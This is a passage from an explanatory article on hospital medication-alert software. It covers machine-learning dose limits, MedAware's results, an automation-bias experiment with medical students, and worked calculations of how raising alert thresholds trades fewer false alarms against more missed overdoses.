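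This approach treats common doses as correct. If doctors at a hospital regularly prescribe too much of a drug for patients with weak kidneys, the limit will rise to allow those doses. A rare but proper dose, such as the very high dose of Bactrim for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, will still trigger an alert. The method also needs many past orders, so it works least well for rarely prescribed drugs. A 2013 Japanese study derived its dose limits from 20,000 orders for the eight medicines that most often caused alerts and tested them on another 10,000.

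That study is one of ten in a review by Graafsma and colleagues of machine learning and related methods for improving hospital medication alerts. These methods find patterns in past data instead of following rules that people have written. The share of alerts that proved correct ranged from 9% to 100%. Hospitals had put the alerts into practice in only two of the ten studies, and no study had tested its model on data from elsewhere. The studies appeared between 2013 and 2022, before large language models were widely used.

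The lack of tests at other hospitals is a serious weakness, because a model trained at one hospital learns that hospital's practices. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) also notes that single-site studies dominate research on artificial intelligence in decision support.

One American study in the review used 3.5 million alerts from 2019 to train a model to predict how users would respond. A hospital could use such a model to hide alerts that doctors would probably override. But at Brigham and Women's, this would have hidden the highest-severity interaction alerts, which prescribers usually overrode by mistake. Training the model on pharmacists' corrections or reviewers' judgments instead avoids this problem, but such data are much scarcer.

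MedAware is commercial software that flags prescriptions that are unusual for the patient. The 2026 article *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* gives a favourable account of its use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The software produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The patient data come from an internal medicine department in 2016–18.

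The eightfold increase is almost certainly in the share of alerts that led doctors to change the prescription, not in the total number of changes. Suppose the old rules produced 10,000 alerts and doctors changed the prescription after 5% of them.

| | Alerts | Share followed by a change | Prescriptions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| New software | 100 | 40% | 40 |

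Replacing the old rules with the new software would eliminate 9,900 alerts but lose up to 460 prescription changes, some of which may have been unnecessary. The two systems also detect different problems. When researchers ran MedAware on records from two Boston medical centres, it produced 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid.

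According to Graafsma and colleagues, the hospital in Israel used the model in addition to its regular alerts. This setup can catch errors that the regular alerts miss, but it does not reduce the number of alerts unless the hospital also switches off some of the regular ones.

The Taiwanese software that flags drugs without a matching diagnosis is a more recent example of machine learning in daily use. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested it on live outpatient prescriptions rather than stored ones. The acceptance rate was 56.6%, but without a comparison group, the study cannot show how many of the records doctors would have corrected anyway. The paper lists a company, AESOP Technology, among the affiliations.

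### What people miss when the software is silent

When a hospital removes an alert, prescribers may not check orders as carefully as they did before they had software. They may assume that an order without a warning is safe. Researchers call this automation bias, the habit of relying on automated cues instead of looking for information oneself.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients in a simulated system. Every case included one medicine the patient clearly should not have, and the students could look up any drug in a standard reference. In a third of the cases, the system gave no alerts, and the researchers told the students so. In another third, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the rest, it failed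 to flag the dangerous medicine and wrongly flagged a safe one.

| | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 159 of 324 cases (49.1%) | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 28 of 338 cases (8.3%) | 5.3% |
| No alert for the danger, false alarm for a safe medicine | 277 of 356 cases (77.8%) | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal. But students who expected alerts and did not get one missed far more errors than students who knew they had to check for themselves. They did so even though the researchers had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference. Interrupting the students or giving them more complicated cases made no significant difference.

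The experiment may exaggerate how much the absence of an alert alone affects prescribing. Each case had only one error, and a student who had just dealt with a false alarm may have thought the problem solved and stopped looking. The students also obeyed most false alarms, whereas experienced prescribers dismiss nearly all alerts. Someone who has learned to distrust alerts may also rely less on their absence. If so, tailoring could have a drawback, because prescribers may rely more on the absence of an alert as their hospital's alerts become more accurate.

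The results make it possible to estimate how complete an alert system has to be. If it flags a share *p* of dangerous orders and prescribers behave like the students, then

share missed = 8.3% × p + 77.8% × (1 − p)

This equals the 49.1% missed without alerts when *p* is about 41%. If *p* is lower, the students would have done better without software.

Real systems are above it but far from complete. Medi-Span scored 94% on the Leapfrog test with every alert switched on and 65.7% with hospitals' own settings. By the formula, students would miss 12% of dangerous orders in the first case and 32% in the second. Practising doctors override far more correct alerts than the students did, so the share missed in a hospital is probably higher in both cases.

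Prescribers usually cannot tell which checks are running, because an order that has passed a check looks the same on screen as one the software never checked. The software apparently never checked Paula Hughes's order for duplicate paracetamol.

A stricter threshold involves the same tradeoff, in smaller steps. In the example below, 100 of 10,000 orders have a dangerously high dose, which is close to the 1.2% error rate in one Korean dataset of children's prescriptions. The other numbers are invented, but the first row has about the same positive predictive value as the Boston high-dose alerts.

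| Alert if the dose exceeds the maximum by | False alarms | Errors flagged | Errors not flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 90 | 10 | 18% |
| 50% | 100 | 75 | 25 | 43% |
| 200% | 10 | 50 | 50 | 83% |

Raising the alert threshold from 5% to 50% removes 20 false alarms for each additional error missed, while raising it from 50% to 200% removes fewer than four. The last row has by far the highest positive predictive value, but half of the errors no longer trigger an alert.

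Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how prescribers respond to the alerts that remain:

errors stopped = errors flagged × share of correct alerts heeded

In Boston, prescribers heeded at most 40% of the correct high-dose alerts. At 40%, the 5% threshold would stop 36 errors. Prescribers would have to heed 48% of correct alerts to stop as many errors with the 50% threshold, and 72% with the 200% threshold.

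If having fewer alerts raised acceptance by a third, as happened with middle-tier alerts in Boston's outpatient clinics, prescribers would heed 53% of them instead of 40%. The 50% threshold would then stop 40 errors, up from 36, but the 200% threshold would stop only 27. If prescribers were no more attentive than before, as seems to have been the case in Baltimore, the 50% threshold would stop only 30 errors, and the hospital would have to decide whether 300 fewer false alarms justified six more overdoses.
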